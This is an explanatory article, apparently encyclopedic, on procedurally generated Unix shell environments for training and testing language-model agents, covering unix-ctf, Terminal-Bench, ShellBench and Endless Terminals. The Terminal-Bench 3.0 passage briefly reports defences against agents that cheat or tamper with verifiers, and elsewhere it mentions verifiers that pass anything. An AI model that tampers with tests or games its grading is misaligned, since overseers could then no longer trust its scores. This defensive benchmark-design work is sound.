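# Procedurally generated Unix shell environments for testing and training language-model agents

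## How agents use a shell, and how shell tasks are generated and scored

A procedurally generated shell environment is a small Linux system that a program builds automatically to train or test an AI agent. The agent is a language model connected to software that runs its commands. It receives an instruction in plain English, types commands and gets a score from an automatic check. Researchers build these environments because agents now do much of their work through typed commands, and training an agent takes far more tasks than people can write by hand. *unix-ctf* (Bradway, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator that hides a short token in the system for the agent to find. Other generators create more ordinary tasks, such as repairing a broken installation.

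### The shell

A shell is the program that reads typed commands and runs them on a Unix or Linux system. Bash is the most familiar. *What is a shell?*, in GNU's Bash manual, describes a shell as both a command interpreter and a programming language. A user can run single commands, or combine them with variables, loops and functions and save the result as a new command. A command is usually the name of a small program followed by options. `ls` lists files, `cat` prints the contents of a file, and `grep` keeps only the lines that match a pattern. A pipe, written as a vertical bar (`|`), sends the output of one command into the next.

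Linux stores metadata about each file in a record called an inode, separate from the file's contents. The metadata includes the file's owner, permissions, size and time of last modification (Linux Programmer's Manual, *inode(7)*). Printing a file does not show its metadata, so a puzzle writer can hide information there. A process, which is a running program, also has properties that other commands can inspect, such as the command line that started it.

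One session from unix-ctf shows several of these pieces together. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, had to find information hidden in the details of an administrator's account. Two of its commands, with their output cut short, were:

```
$ cat /etc/passwd | grep -E "root|admin"
sysadmin2024:x:1001:1001:System Admin,ZmxhZ3syM2FiZGM0NGI5ODliMjJjfQ==,...
$ echo "ZmxhZ3syM2FiZGM0NGI5ODliMjJjfQ==" | base64 -d
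flag{23abdc44b989b22c}
```

The file `/etc/passwd` lists the system's user accounts, one per line, in seven colon-separated fields. The first command prints the file and pipes it to `grep`, which keeps the lines containing "root" or "admin". The fifth field normally holds free-text details about the account's owner. Here it also holds a string in base64, a way of writing arbitrary data in ordinary characters, which the second command decodes. An agent searching the disk for the word "flag" would have missed this string because its encoded form does not contain the word.

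Giving a model free use of a real computer is risky, so agents normally work inside a container. Docker's *What is a container?* describes this as an ordinary process that runs in isolation, with its own files, its own view of the system and limits on memory and processor time. It starts from an image, a read-only package of files. Anything the container writes goes into a separate layer that is deleted with the container, so repeated attempts can start from the same state. Many tasks can also share a base image, a ready-made system, instead of each needing its own. Containers start in about a second because they all use the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. Sharing the kernel also makes them less isolated than virtual machines, which each boot their own.

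### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a guide for developers who connect the company's models to a shell, describes how a model runs commands through the developer's application. The model replies with a command, and the application runs it in a Bash process and returns the output, including any error messages, as text. The model then replies with another command or answers in words. The Bash process stays open between commands, so changes of directory and new files carry over to the next step. A command that waits for keyboard input would block the session forever, so the application needs a time limit, after which it kills the process and reports the failure to the model.

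Some agents work at a lower level. Terminus 2, the reference agent for the benchmark Terminal-Bench, has a terminal window as its only tool. The model sends keystrokes to the terminal and receives its current output before each new step (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026, *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*).

The loop ends when the model stops or reaches a limit on turns. In *Local LLMs for NL2Bash*, Jacobs, Lapon and Naessens allowed three turns for tasks that a single command can generally solve, while unix-ctf allows eighteen. Haiku needed three for the session above. The limit holds down costs but also affects the score, since an agent that would have found the answer one turn later counts as a failure. A rollout is one complete attempt by an agent at one environment.

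The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, says a bash tool has become "the dominant way" to give a text-only model control of a computer. The Terminal-Bench announcement gives four reasons: terminals work in text, which language models handle best; they offer fine control over the machine; they fit easily inside a container; and people already do real work in them.

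Experimental evidence also supports giving agents a shell. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the same office tasks with different sets of tools. On a benchmark that simulates a software company, Opus 4.8 averaged 44.9% with a catalogue of typed tools, each of which performs one fixed operation. With Bash alone it averaged 69.4% and used less than a third as many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. GPT-5.5 gained almost as much. These gains are probably due in part to the fact that one shell call can do several things; the median call on this benchmark contained four commands. On a second benchmark, of work for bankers, consultants and lawyers, the gains were only five to seven percentage points. The software-company benchmark comes without a tool catalogue, so the researchers wrote the 60 typed tools themselves,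 and a better set might have narrowed the gap.

### What a task consists of

Many shell tasks now follow the layout of Harbor, a framework for running agents on tasks. Harbor's *Task Structure* describes a task as a directory. One file contains the agent's instructions, and a Dockerfile, the recipe for an image, defines the container. A configuration file sets time and memory limits and controls whether the container can access the internet. A test script acts as the verifier, the automatic check of whether the agent succeeded, and writes a number, typically 1 or 0, to a reward file. Harbor copies the tests into the container at run time, so the image doesn't need to include them. The container, instructions and verifier together make up an environment.

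A task may also include a reference solution, a script that does the job correctly, which is mainly used to test the task itself. Reflection kept a shell task only if the reference solution scored 1 in all five of its runs and a script that did nothing scored 0 in all five of its own. The first check catches impossible tasks and erratic verifiers, and the second catches verifiers that pass anything. Generated tasks often lack a reference solution. Pi and colleagues left them out because they judged correct ones too difficult to produce without human checking.

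A verifier that passes both checks can still measure the wrong thing. Jacobs and colleagues report that early tests of shell skill compared the model's command with a single reference answer, although many different commands have the same effect. Later tests ran the command and checked what had changed. One of them, InterCode, tracked changes with Git, a tool for recording versions of files, so it missed changes outside certain directories and changes to a file's owner or permissions. A grader using this record cannot distinguish an agent that correctly changed a file's owner from one that did nothing.

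Capture the flag avoids most of this trouble. In this security exercise, the organiser hides a token, the flag, and a competitor proves success by producing it. Bradway and colleagues chose the format because the verifier only has to compare two strings, and because a designer can place a flag behind a particular feature of the operating system. However, the comparison doesn't show how the agent found the flag, so an agent that stumbles on it in a leftover script gets the same score as one that worked out where it was hidden.

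### Fixed sets and generators

The best-known shell benchmarks are small sets of tasks written by hand. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, and Cybench and NYU CTF Bench, two collections of security exercises, have 40 and 200. Procedural generation replaces such a list with a program that combines fixed rules with random choices. In a capture-the-flag generator, these choices might include the flag's text and the directory that holds it. A starting number, called the seed, determines the choices, so a researcher can reuse a seed to repeat a test or change it to produce a new instance.

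For a test, 89 good tasks may be enough, but training can require far more. Reflection's main reinforcement-learning run used over 100 million rollouts in four weeks, on nearly a million tasks that the company had selected from several million. The tasks covered mathematics and programming as well as shell work. Reflection generated some, bought others and took the rest from public sources. If the company had used only 89 tasks, each would have come up more than a million times, and the model could have memorized the answers instead of learning the skill.

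Memorised answers are a problem for testing too, because published tasks find their way into training data. To guard against this, Reflection split every text into overlapping runs of seven characters and compared each training task with the test tasks. It discarded a training task if, of all the distinct runs in that task and a test task combined, at least 80% appeared in both. This catches light edits, but Reflection acknowledges that paraphrases and translations can get through. A generator can protect more directly by creating a new flag for every instance, which makes a remembered flag useless, but a model can still remember the trick. If every flag sits in the fifth field of `/etc/passwd`, the agent only needs to learn to look there. A sound experiment therefore needs a holdout, meaning a set of tasks used only for testing, and the holdout should contain hiding methods the model has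 not practised as well as new flags.

### How training uses the score

In supervised fine-tuning, researchers collect transcripts of a capable agent working on a set of tasks and train a model to predict, token by token, what that agent wrote. Pi and colleagues trained their models this way. Some of their tasks had no verifier, because imitation requires only a transcript, not a score. The drawback is that the model learns only from another agent's attempts.

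Reinforcement learning lets the model learn from its own attempts. The verifier scores each attempt 1 or 0, and training makes the model's choices more likely if the attempt did better than expected and less likely if it did worse. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO, 2017) trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected score, and limits how much the model can gain from a large change in a single update. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps this limit but drops the critic. According to *OR Else* (2026), GRPO first appeared in DeepSeekMath, a project of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which later applied it on a larger scale to its reasoning model R1.

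Under GRPO the model attempts the same task several times, and the average of the group serves as the expectation. For $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. A positive advantage raises the probability of what the model wrote in that rollout, and a negative one lowers it. The whole rollout has a single advantage, so a pointless command in a successful attempt gets the same encouragement as the decisive one. With four rollouts and a pass/fail reward, the arithmetic looks like this:

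| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the last two rows the formula would divide zero by zero, so in practice programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage zero. *F-GRPO* (2026) points out that a group with identical rewards gives no learning signal. The model therefore learns nothing from four failures at a hard task or four successes at an easy one, though both use computing time. Groups with very few successes are not much better. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) notes that the update then depends on the one or two attempts that happened to work, which makes it noisy.

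A generator therefore has to produce tasks that suit the model being trained. A broken, unsolvable task gets the same zero on every rollout as one that is merely difficult. Reflection filtered out tasks on which all or most rollouts in a group got the same extreme score. Each unix-ctf container has eight hidden flags, so that rollouts can differ in how many they find.

Updating every weight in a model takes a lot of computing resources. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues published in 2022, keeps the original weights fixed. It adds a correction $BA$ to a weight matrix $W$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices, and trains only those two. Their shared dimension is the rank. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while the two thin matrices in a rank-32 correction have 262,144 in total, less than 2% as many. Bradway and colleagues used rank 32 to train a model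 with eight billion parameters.

Researchers often report results as pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds. Pass@1 is the average success rate. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, then pass@k equals $1 - (1 - p)^k$. For example, an agent that solves a task one time in five has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@16 of 97% on that task. A generator that keeps a task whenever some solver succeeds at least once in sixteen tries will admit many tasks that the solver usually fails.

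## What counts as Unix competence, and what terminal benchmarks measure

An agent can score well on a shell benchmark because it knows the operating system or because it programs well. Bradway and colleagues argue that most benchmarks reward programming. They built unix-ctf to train knowledge of the operating system, which they call Unix competence. Their argument depends on a definition of Unix competence that is harder to apply than it looks, and on a rough count of the existing tasks that meet it.

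### The definition

They define a task as testing Unix competence if its solution depends on a feature of the operating system, the shell or a file format that has "no clean analogue in ordinary general-purpose programming". They contrast this with coding in a terminal, where the agent produces a substantial program, such as an interpreter or a small neural network. The agent then uses the shell only to write, compile and test the program, so a solver who knew Python well but Unix badly could still succeed.

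The paper's main example uses extended attributes, which are named pieces of text that a Linux user can attach to a file and that are stored apart from the file's contents. The session below follows the paper's scripts. The first two commands create a file and attach the flag to it, and the others look for the flag.

```
$ echo "nothing to see here" > decoy.txt
$ setfattr -n user.secret -v "$(echo -n "$flag" | base64)" decoy.txt
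$ cat decoy.txt
nothing to see here
$ grep -r "flag{" .
$ getfattr --only-values -n user.secret decoy.txt | base64 -d
flag{a3b1c9...}
```

The flag is stored in an extended attribute named `user.secret`, which `getfattr` can read. `cat` and `grep` read only the file's contents, and `ls -l` and `stat` print only ordinary metadata, so none of them shows the flag. They would miss it even without the base64 encoding. An agent that doesn't know the attribute's name can list every extended attribute on every file, so in practice the task tests whether the agent knows that extended attributes exist and thinks to check them.

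Switching to Python does not remove the dependence on the operating system, because `os.getxattr` uses the same system call (a request to the kernel) as `getfattr`. Bradway and colleagues conclude that this dependence is "irreducible".

That argument is too broad, because a Python program that opens a file, lists a directory or changes a file's permissions also relies on system calls. The function that changes permissions, `os.chmod`, is as thin a wrapper as `os.getxattr`, and the main difference is that more programmers have heard of `chmod`. Yet the researchers' rubric, the written instructions they gave a model for sorting tasks, lists `chmod` among the commands with a clean Python equivalent.

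### Hard cases

The definition of Unix competence includes file formats, so it covers knowledge that applies well beyond Unix. For example, one technique in unix-ctf hides a flag in a custom field of an X.509 certificate, the file that a website uses to prove its identity. The command `openssl x509 -text` prints the flag, but X.509 is an international standard and OpenSSL also runs on Windows. Other techniques hide a flag in the metadata of a PDF, a JPEG image or a FLAC recording. Knowing where to look in such files helps an investigator on any kind of computer.

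Awk is a small language for processing text line by line, and it is about as characteristic of Unix as any tool. The rubric excludes it because Python can do the same work in a few lines. For example, `awk '{print $3}' access.log` prints the third word of every line, and a Python version takes about three lines. The rubric also excludes the `sqlite3` command, which manages databases that are each stored in one file, because Python's standard library has a module for SQLite.

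Part of the boundary is accidental because it depends on what Python's standard library includes. The library has no general certificate parser, although a popular add-on package provides one. Python 3.14 added a module for Zstandard, a compression format that one of the unix-ctf techniques uses, so the same task may need a Unix command under Python 3.13 but have a clean Python solution under 3.14.

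Quoting is harder to classify. Suppose a variable called `name` holds the file name `old notes.txt`. In Bash, `rm $name` tries to delete two files, `old` and `notes.txt`, because the shell splits the value at the space. `rm "$name"` deletes the right one. Python has no counterpart to this rule, so quoting seems to meet the definition. However, the rubric's test is whether a competent Python programmer who knew nothing of Unix beyond how to launch a command could solve the task from its instructions. Such a programmer would call `os.remove(name)` and avoid the problem, so by this test quoting seems not to count.

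Job control is just as hard to classify. It lets a user pause a running command with Ctrl-Z, continue it in the background and return it to the foreground later. It works through signals, short notices that the kernel delivers to a process, and signals count as Unix competence under the rubric. But job control is also everyday knowledge for people who work in a terminal, which counts against it under the rubric's other condition.

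### The obscurity condition

For a task to count, its reference solution must use a feature that "most engineers would not know to look for without being told". The definition at the start of the paper contains no such requirement. Its effect is visible in the rubric's own examples:

| Feature | How a Python programmer would reach it | Does the rubric count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Extended attributes | `os.getxattr`, on Linux only | Yes |
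| File dates before 1970 | `os.stat` | Yes |
| Custom fields in X.509 certificates | An add-on package | Yes |
| Git's internal commands | By running `git` | Yes |
| Everyday Git commands | By running `git` | No |
| File permissions | `os.chmod` | No |
| SQLite databases | The `sqlite3` module | No |
| Awk | Ordinary string handling | No |

How obscure a feature is explains the last column better than the middle column does. Git's internal commands count and its common ones do not, although Git works much the same on every major operating system. A file date before 1970 counts even though Python can detect it by checking whether a number is negative. Access control lists, a more detailed form of file permissions, also count, but ordinary permissions do not.

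Obscure features are worth including in a training set because the strongest models have little left to learn from simple commands. Doroshenko, who tracks benchmark results in a newsletter, lists scores of 100% on NL2Bash, the collection behind InterCode-Bash, and on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 beginners' security puzzles. A search for hidden data is also a fair test of whether an agent looks beyond file contents unprompted.

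But the condition leaves out much of what competence involves. An administrator who quotes file names correctly, keeps a long job running after logging out and writes a reliable pipeline may never have used `getfattr`. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of real-world terminal work, raises nearly the opposite concern, that tasks in earlier benchmarks often differ from what developers actually do, so a high score may be weak evidence of skill at routine terminal work. Both criticisms could be right, but adding more tasks about certificate fields would not address the second.

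The condition also wrongly depends on what human engineers would know. The solver is a language model whose training text almost certainly included the manual pages for these tools, so it may be familiar with details that an engineer would find obscure.

The instructions can also make a task easier. In the `/etc/passwd` session, they pointed Claude Haiku 4.5 to an administrator's account. In another session from the paper, they mentioned mail with a custom header containing encoded data, and Haiku needed only four turns. Each hint supplied much of what solvers are expected to think of unaided under the rubric.

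Drawing a single line between Unix skills and other skills may be the wrong approach. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the competence of terminal agents with a profile of seven dimensions. A profile can show that an agent is good at one thing and poor at another without first settling which of them counts as Unix competence.

### Sorting existing tasks

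Bradway and colleagues used gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, as a judge to measure how much Unix competence existing benchmarks test. For each task, the judge received the instructions, the reference solution and the grading rules, then returned one of four classes and a one-sentence reason.

Besides Unix competence, the classes were shell-flavoured coding, general programming and "other". Shell-flavoured coding means short combinations of familiar tools such as `find`, `grep` and `awk`. General programming covers substantial programs, including those for machine learning and code-breaking. The "other" class includes web attacks, ciphers that a person could solve on paper, and trivia.

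The judge sorted nine collections, one of which was the unix-ctf library itself:

| Collection | Tasks sorted | What they were |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 241 | All tasks in one folder of the public repository |
| InterCode-Bash | 200 | Requests in English that call for Bash commands |
| NYU CTF Bench | 200 | Security-competition challenges |
| unix-ctf | 155 | One example of each technique |
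| Nemotron-Terminal | 135 | A sample of generated tasks, all from the easy tier |
| Endless Terminals | 120 | Tasks that a language model wrote in full |
| InterCode-CTF | 100 | Puzzles from a 2019 student competition |
| Cybench | 43 | Security-competition challenges |
| AgentBench-OS | 26 | The development set of an operating-system benchmark |

The researchers report that the share of Unix competence "rarely exceeds 30%" in six of the outside collections (all except Endless Terminals and InterCode-CTF). They describe the rest as general programming or combinations of tools that usually have a short Python equivalent. They consider SWE-bench, a collection of bugs to fix in Python projects, even further from Unix, but did not include it in the sorting.

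This is a useful first estimate, and the direction is believable, but the 30% figure is much less reliable. The most serious problem is in the Terminal-Bench row. The paper labels it Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks, but the judge sorted 241, so at least 152 of them are not part of that version.

A benchmark may not include every task in its repository. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, noted that the official score for an earlier version used only 80 of the 100 public tasks. If 30% of the repository's 241 tasks tested Unix competence, that would be about 72 tasks. The share in version 2.0 could be anywhere from zero to 81%, depending on how many of those 72 were among the 89 official tasks. Neither extreme is likely, but the share among the 241 tasks doesn't determine the share among the 89.

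Another weakness is that the classification depends on the judge's opinion of what most engineers would know, and the researchers report no comparison with human judgements. They applied the rubric once, without adjusting it for any benchmark. Separately, they used three judges, including gpt-5.4-nano, to rate task quality on a five-point scale. The three broadly agreed on which tasks were better overall, but for the variety of tools in the unix-ctf tasks, gpt-5.4-nano gave an average of 2.51 and another judge gave 4.11. The variety rating and the classification both depend on which tools count as ordinary, so a different judge might have produced a different classification.

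Two of the samples are also limited. If 8 of the 26 AgentBench-OS tasks tested Unix competence, the share would be 31%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 50%. The Nemotron-Terminal sample contains only easy tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that harder ones may differ.

Some challenges in the security collections involve attacking a website, which the rubric puts under "other", so the low share of Unix competence in those collections does not necessarily mean that they test programming. A collection full of cryptography and web security can contain little Unix competence, and an agent that only knew how to write Python programs might still do badly on it.

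The unix-ctf library does not fully meet the rubric either. Its 155 techniques include `awk_field`, `sqlite_query` and `gzip_file`, named after three tools that the rubric excludes. `awk_field` has 15 variants (different pairs of scripts for hiding and recovering a flag by the same technique), while the median technique has two. Roughly 48 of the 155 techniques belong to three families, which cover text tools, text encodings and compressed archives, and Python can handle most of those in a few lines. Bradway and colleagues acknowledge that the largest families are general-purpose and that the distinctive ones are smaller. The library has more unusual material than the benchmarks they criticise, but it also trains skills other than Unix competence.

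A more basic gap is that the researchers sorted tasks but did not test solvers. They write that someone fluent in Python and weak in Unix could pass a substantial fraction of Terminal-Bench 2.0. One could test this by giving a model the same tasks twice, once with a full shell and once with only a Python interpreter that cannot launch other programs. If the scores barely differed, the claim would have strong support. Sorting tasks by content also doesn't show that Unix and programming are separate abilities in models. To show that, some models would have to do well on the Unix tasks and badly on the programming tasks, and others the reverse.

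### Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench is the benchmark developers cite most often for terminal work, and the one Bradway and colleagues most want to correct. Researchers at Stanford University and the Laude Institute led its first release. Its tasks range from system administration and security to machine learning and scientific computing.

The Terminal-Bench launch announcement described three attempts by agents, which show how varied the required skills are. In one, the agent had to use an unfamiliar encryption program and learned how from its `--help` page. In another, it had to build the Linux kernel from source, but it opened nano, a text editor that fills the terminal window, failed to operate it properly and gave up. In the third, it had to fit two peaks in a Raman spectrum, which measures how a material scatters light. The data gave wavelengths in nanometres, but the agent looked for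 the peaks at positions in a different unit and then accepted a nonsensical result with negative peak heights.

The third failure had nothing to do with the shell. The trouble with nano was a shell problem, but a classification like the one in the unix-ctf paper would probably miss it, because the judge is given the reference solution, a script that doesn't need to open an editor. A description of the task doesn't show how an agent will handle an interactive program, a hung command or a confusing error, since that depends on what the agent does along the way.

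The benchmark has since gone through several versions:

| Version | Tasks | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2025) | 80 | First release |
| 2.0 (November 2025) | 89 | Harder tasks, tighter specifications and the Harbor framework |
| 2.1 | 89 | Repairs to defective tasks |
| 3.0 | 74 | Harder tasks across seven domains |
| 4.0 | 66 | Eight tasks removed, 19 repaired, longer time limits |
| 4.1 | 66 | Updated verifiers |

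The second version of Terminal-Bench came out on 7 November 2025, according to the project's *News* page. This version dropped the easiest tasks and some that no longer worked, including one that required downloading a YouTube video and was disrupted when the site changed its defences against bots. Snorkel AI, a data company that supports the project, explains in *Terminal-Bench 2.0* that the verifiers check the final state of the container, so an agent may take any route to it.

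Human checking did not catch every defect. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited version 2.0 with automated tests and a language-model judge and found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks (31%). Some instructions were too specific, some verifiers did not check enough, and some tasks had broken when outside software changed.

With the repairs in version 2.1, scores across 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the ranking barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). Version 2.0 was therefore better at comparing agents than at measuring how much they could do. It also wasted computation. On the tasks that changed, 28.8% of the tokens in attempts it marked as failures went to work that version 2.1 accepts as solvable.

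By October 2026, top scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 were close to the benchmark's ceiling. On Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 87.64% and GPT-6 Astra scored 87.27%. Both ran in the same agent program, Terminus 2, so the choice of program did not affect the comparison.

Version 3.0 was designed to leave the best models more room to improve. The top scores at its launch were 34.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 33.8% for Claude Fable 5, which had scored 83.8% on version 2.1. The new version also separated models that had scored similarly. Fable 5's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 grew from 4.9 points on version 2.1 to 12.7 points on version 3.0.

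The developers also changed how they build and check tasks. According to the announcement of Terminal-Bench 3.0, they test each new task with a capable agent, the reference solution and an agent that tries to cheat. The verifier now runs in its own container, which receives only the finished files, so an agent has less chance to tamper with the tests. Agents have open internet access but are instructed not to look up solutions, an instruction the developers call "surprisingly effective".

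The finished files include computer-aided designs, music scores, chip designs, formal proofs and database snapshots. For many of these, the terminal is only where the agent does the work. The developers first promised to measure an agent's ability to use the terminal, but their later announcement describes code and the command line as tools for a widening range of work. Bradway and colleagues' criticism fits the first description better, since a music score is poor evidence of Unix knowledge but the developers no longer present it as such.

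The developers kept most of these tasks in version 4.0. They removed two because every current model solved them every time, two because models refused them, two because solutions had become public, and two for other problems. They also raised the time limit for every task to eight hours after finding that slow runs had caused some failures. On Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* page, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranks first with 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%.

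The models that scored 67% were newer than those that scored 34%, but they also had more time and worked on repaired tasks, so the rise can't be credited to the models alone. Removing the two tasks that every model solved would by itself have lowered the scores.

Users can now tell from Terminal-Bench's version numbers which results they can compare. According to the notes on version 4.0, a change in the first number means that the tasks or the agents' resources have changed, so researchers must run their agents again. If the second number changes, they only need to regrade the saved results. If the third changes, old scores remain valid. Version 4.1 kept the same 66 tasks but updated the verifiers, so researchers didn't need to rerun their agents.

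The unix-ctf classification does not cover versions 3.0 or 4.0, so their share of Unix competence is unknown. The growing variety of professional work suggests that it probably has not risen.

Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, the scientific offshoot, goes further in the same direction, with 70 tasks from researchers' own work in fields from neuroscience to aerospace engineering. Agents analyse data, run simulations, reconstruct images and prove theorems. Each task has its own tests for grading the results.

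Researchers proposed 920 tasks, reviewers approved 464 of the ideas, and 70 finished tasks made it into the release. At launch, Claude Opus 5 solved 30.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 22.4%, and Claude Fable 5 21.4%. The order was different in the mathematical sciences, where Terminal-Bench's announcement reports that Fable 5 (33.3%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (31.4%) both beat Opus 5. All the agents had a terminal, so such a difference probably reflects their mathematics more than their command of the shell.

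### ShellBench

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, November 2026) is even further from a test of shell skill, despite its name. It sets agents 100 everyday jobs, such as checking a bill, choosing a clinic appointment or planning a dinner. Koc, Washikar and colleagues stress that these are personal requests, not professional ones, although many involve the spreadsheets, calendars and email of ordinary office work. Agents use the terminal, other tools and connections to simulated applications.

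The tasks are based on about 10.5 million anonymised requests to AI assistants, which the researchers grouped by similarity. A language model then wrote a short scenario for each of 233 common types of request, and developers built tasks from these scenarios in Harbor's format. The workspaces hold a median of 188 files, often including outdated or contradictory records.

Ten tasks have ordinary code tests. A language model grades the other 90 against lists of requirements, and an agent must meet every requirement to pass. More than half of these requirements concern safety, such as keeping private information out of a reply.

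One task asks for a restaurant that every guest can reach, afford and eat at. A saved listing shows one candidate as open, but according to an email it is closed that evening for a private event. Agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, yet only 152 attempts passed. Of the rest, 331 failed only because the answer did not name the files that supported the group's budget or timing, an omission that neither Linux knowledge nor programming ability would have prevented.

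GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 62.5%, and the weakest of the 12 models scored 18.8%. The researchers ran the models in five harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its files and tools. Across the 11 models that ran in all five, the average score for each harness was between 42.9% and 45.2%. The choice of model therefore affected scores far more than the choice of harness, although a few model-harness pairs were exceptions. For example, Muse Wonder Full scored 9.2 points below its own average in Claude Code.

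Success was also inconsistent. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts but only 48.8% all three times. Some of the variation may come from the grading model, which judged each attempt once. The researchers checked that model by having people grade 290 of its decisions without seeing its verdicts. A similar check on a few hundred of the tasks that gpt-5.4-nano sorted would show how reliable the 30% figure is.

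## Endless Terminals: a language model writes the whole task

People propose, write and review the tasks in Terminal-Bench one at a time. *Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026) automates this work with language models. A model writes the instructions, the container and the tests, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then attempts each task to check that it can be solved. The pipeline produced 3,255 tasks without human annotation. Agents trained on them improved a great deal on similar tasks, but only slightly on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

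### One task through the four stages

Barnes later published a collection of tasks in the same format, *processrl terminal environments*, under the Endless Terminals label. One of its tasks illustrates the process. The agent has to read a small monitoring log of processor and memory readings for several services and write a capacity report. The task is not one of the original 3,255, but its files correspond to the parts that Gandhi and colleagues describe.

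The generator builds a prompt by choosing at random from three lists: categories, such as log analysis or database queries; levels of complexity, from a single command to a long sequence; and scenarios, such as an engineer debugging logs. The model replies with an instruction, phrased as a request to an AI assistant, and a separate ground truth text that gives the exact file contents, paths and expected results. The agent never sees the ground truth. For the capacity task, the instruction names the input table and the one file the agent must create. The task's test file retains the correct answers. For example, the report must give the sample count as 12 and list the cache as the service with the highest peak memory use. The line for average processor use must read `highest_avg_cpu_service=worker:77.5`.

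Specifying the data and the answers together gives the later stages something to check against, but the answers could still be wrong. If the model had miscalculated the average of 77.5, every correct report would fail.

**Container.** The model next writes a container definition and a test of the starting state. The definition for the capacity task starts from Ubuntu 22.04, installs Python and the testing program pytest, and creates the working directories. A starting-state test for this task would check that the table is in the location given in the instruction. The pipeline builds the container and runs the test inside it. If the test fails, the model receives the error output and tries again, for up to three rounds. The pipeline discards any task that still lacks a working container.

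**Final tests.** The model uses the hidden ground truth to write tests for the finished work. In the capacity task, these tests compare the report with the expected lines. The pipeline first runs the final tests in the untouched container, where they must fail. This removes tasks that are already complete at the start and tests that would pass anything.

**Solvability filter.** Finally, o3 attempts the task 16 times, and the pipeline keeps the task if at least one attempt passes. The filter takes the place of a reference solution, which these tasks don't have. It is good at catching instructions that leave out something the tests require. For example, if the capacity instruction didn't specify one decimal place and o3 wrote `worker:77.50` every time, all 16 attempts would fail and the pipeline would discard the task.

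About half of the candidates failed this filter. Only 17.5% of tasks survived when Bradway and colleagues reproduced the pipeline, so the yield may depend heavily on the details of the set-up. File operations are the largest category in the original set, followed by log management. Each task has fixed data and a fixed answer, so the variety comes from having many tasks rather than new versions of each one.

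### Training and transfer

Gandhi and colleagues trained three small models with PPO, which uses a critic to estimate the expected score. They kept the agent program deliberately simple. On each turn, the model could reason in words and then send one command to a shell that stayed open throughout the attempt. The model had no special tools and could not use interactive programs such as the text editor vim. An attempt scored 1 if the final tests passed and 0 otherwise.

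During training, each model made 16 attempts per task, of up to 16 turns each. The two smaller models trained for about two days on four Nvidia A100 processors, and the largest trained for about eight hours on eight newer B200s. The largest, Qwen3-8B-openthinker-sft, had a head start because its developers had already fine-tuned it on 15,000 transcripts of a stronger model, GLM-4.6, doing shell and bug-fixing tasks.

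The table gives success rates before and after training:

| Model | Held-out generated tasks | OpenThinker development set | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0% → 18.2% | 0.0% → 1.0% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7% → 53.3% | 3.9% → 8.5% | 2.2% → 3.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-openthinker-sft | 42.6% → 59.0% | 9.7% → 10.2% | 1.1% → 6.7% |

The held-out tasks were new to the models but came from the same generator, with the same categories and style of test. The large gains in that column therefore show that the models learned this kind of task. The gains were much smaller on the OpenThinker set, which comes from a separate project and includes general software engineering.

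On Terminal-Bench 2.0, one task is worth 1.1 percentage points, so the gains are about two tasks for Llama, one for Qwen2.5 and five for Qwen3. Averaging the scores after training over five runs reduces the noise, but a gain of one task is still too small to mean much.

The Qwen3 result is better supported. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested an 8B model trained on Endless Terminals and measured 6.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. This supports the final score but not the size of the gain, because they did not report the same model's score before reinforcement learning. They also trained a Qwen3-8B model purely by imitation, on about 78,000 transcripts from a wider range of sources. It matched the 6.4% score of the Endless Terminals model, which had been trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning. Across four terminal benchmarks,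 the Endless Terminals model did somewhat better, averaging 14.7% against 12.5%.

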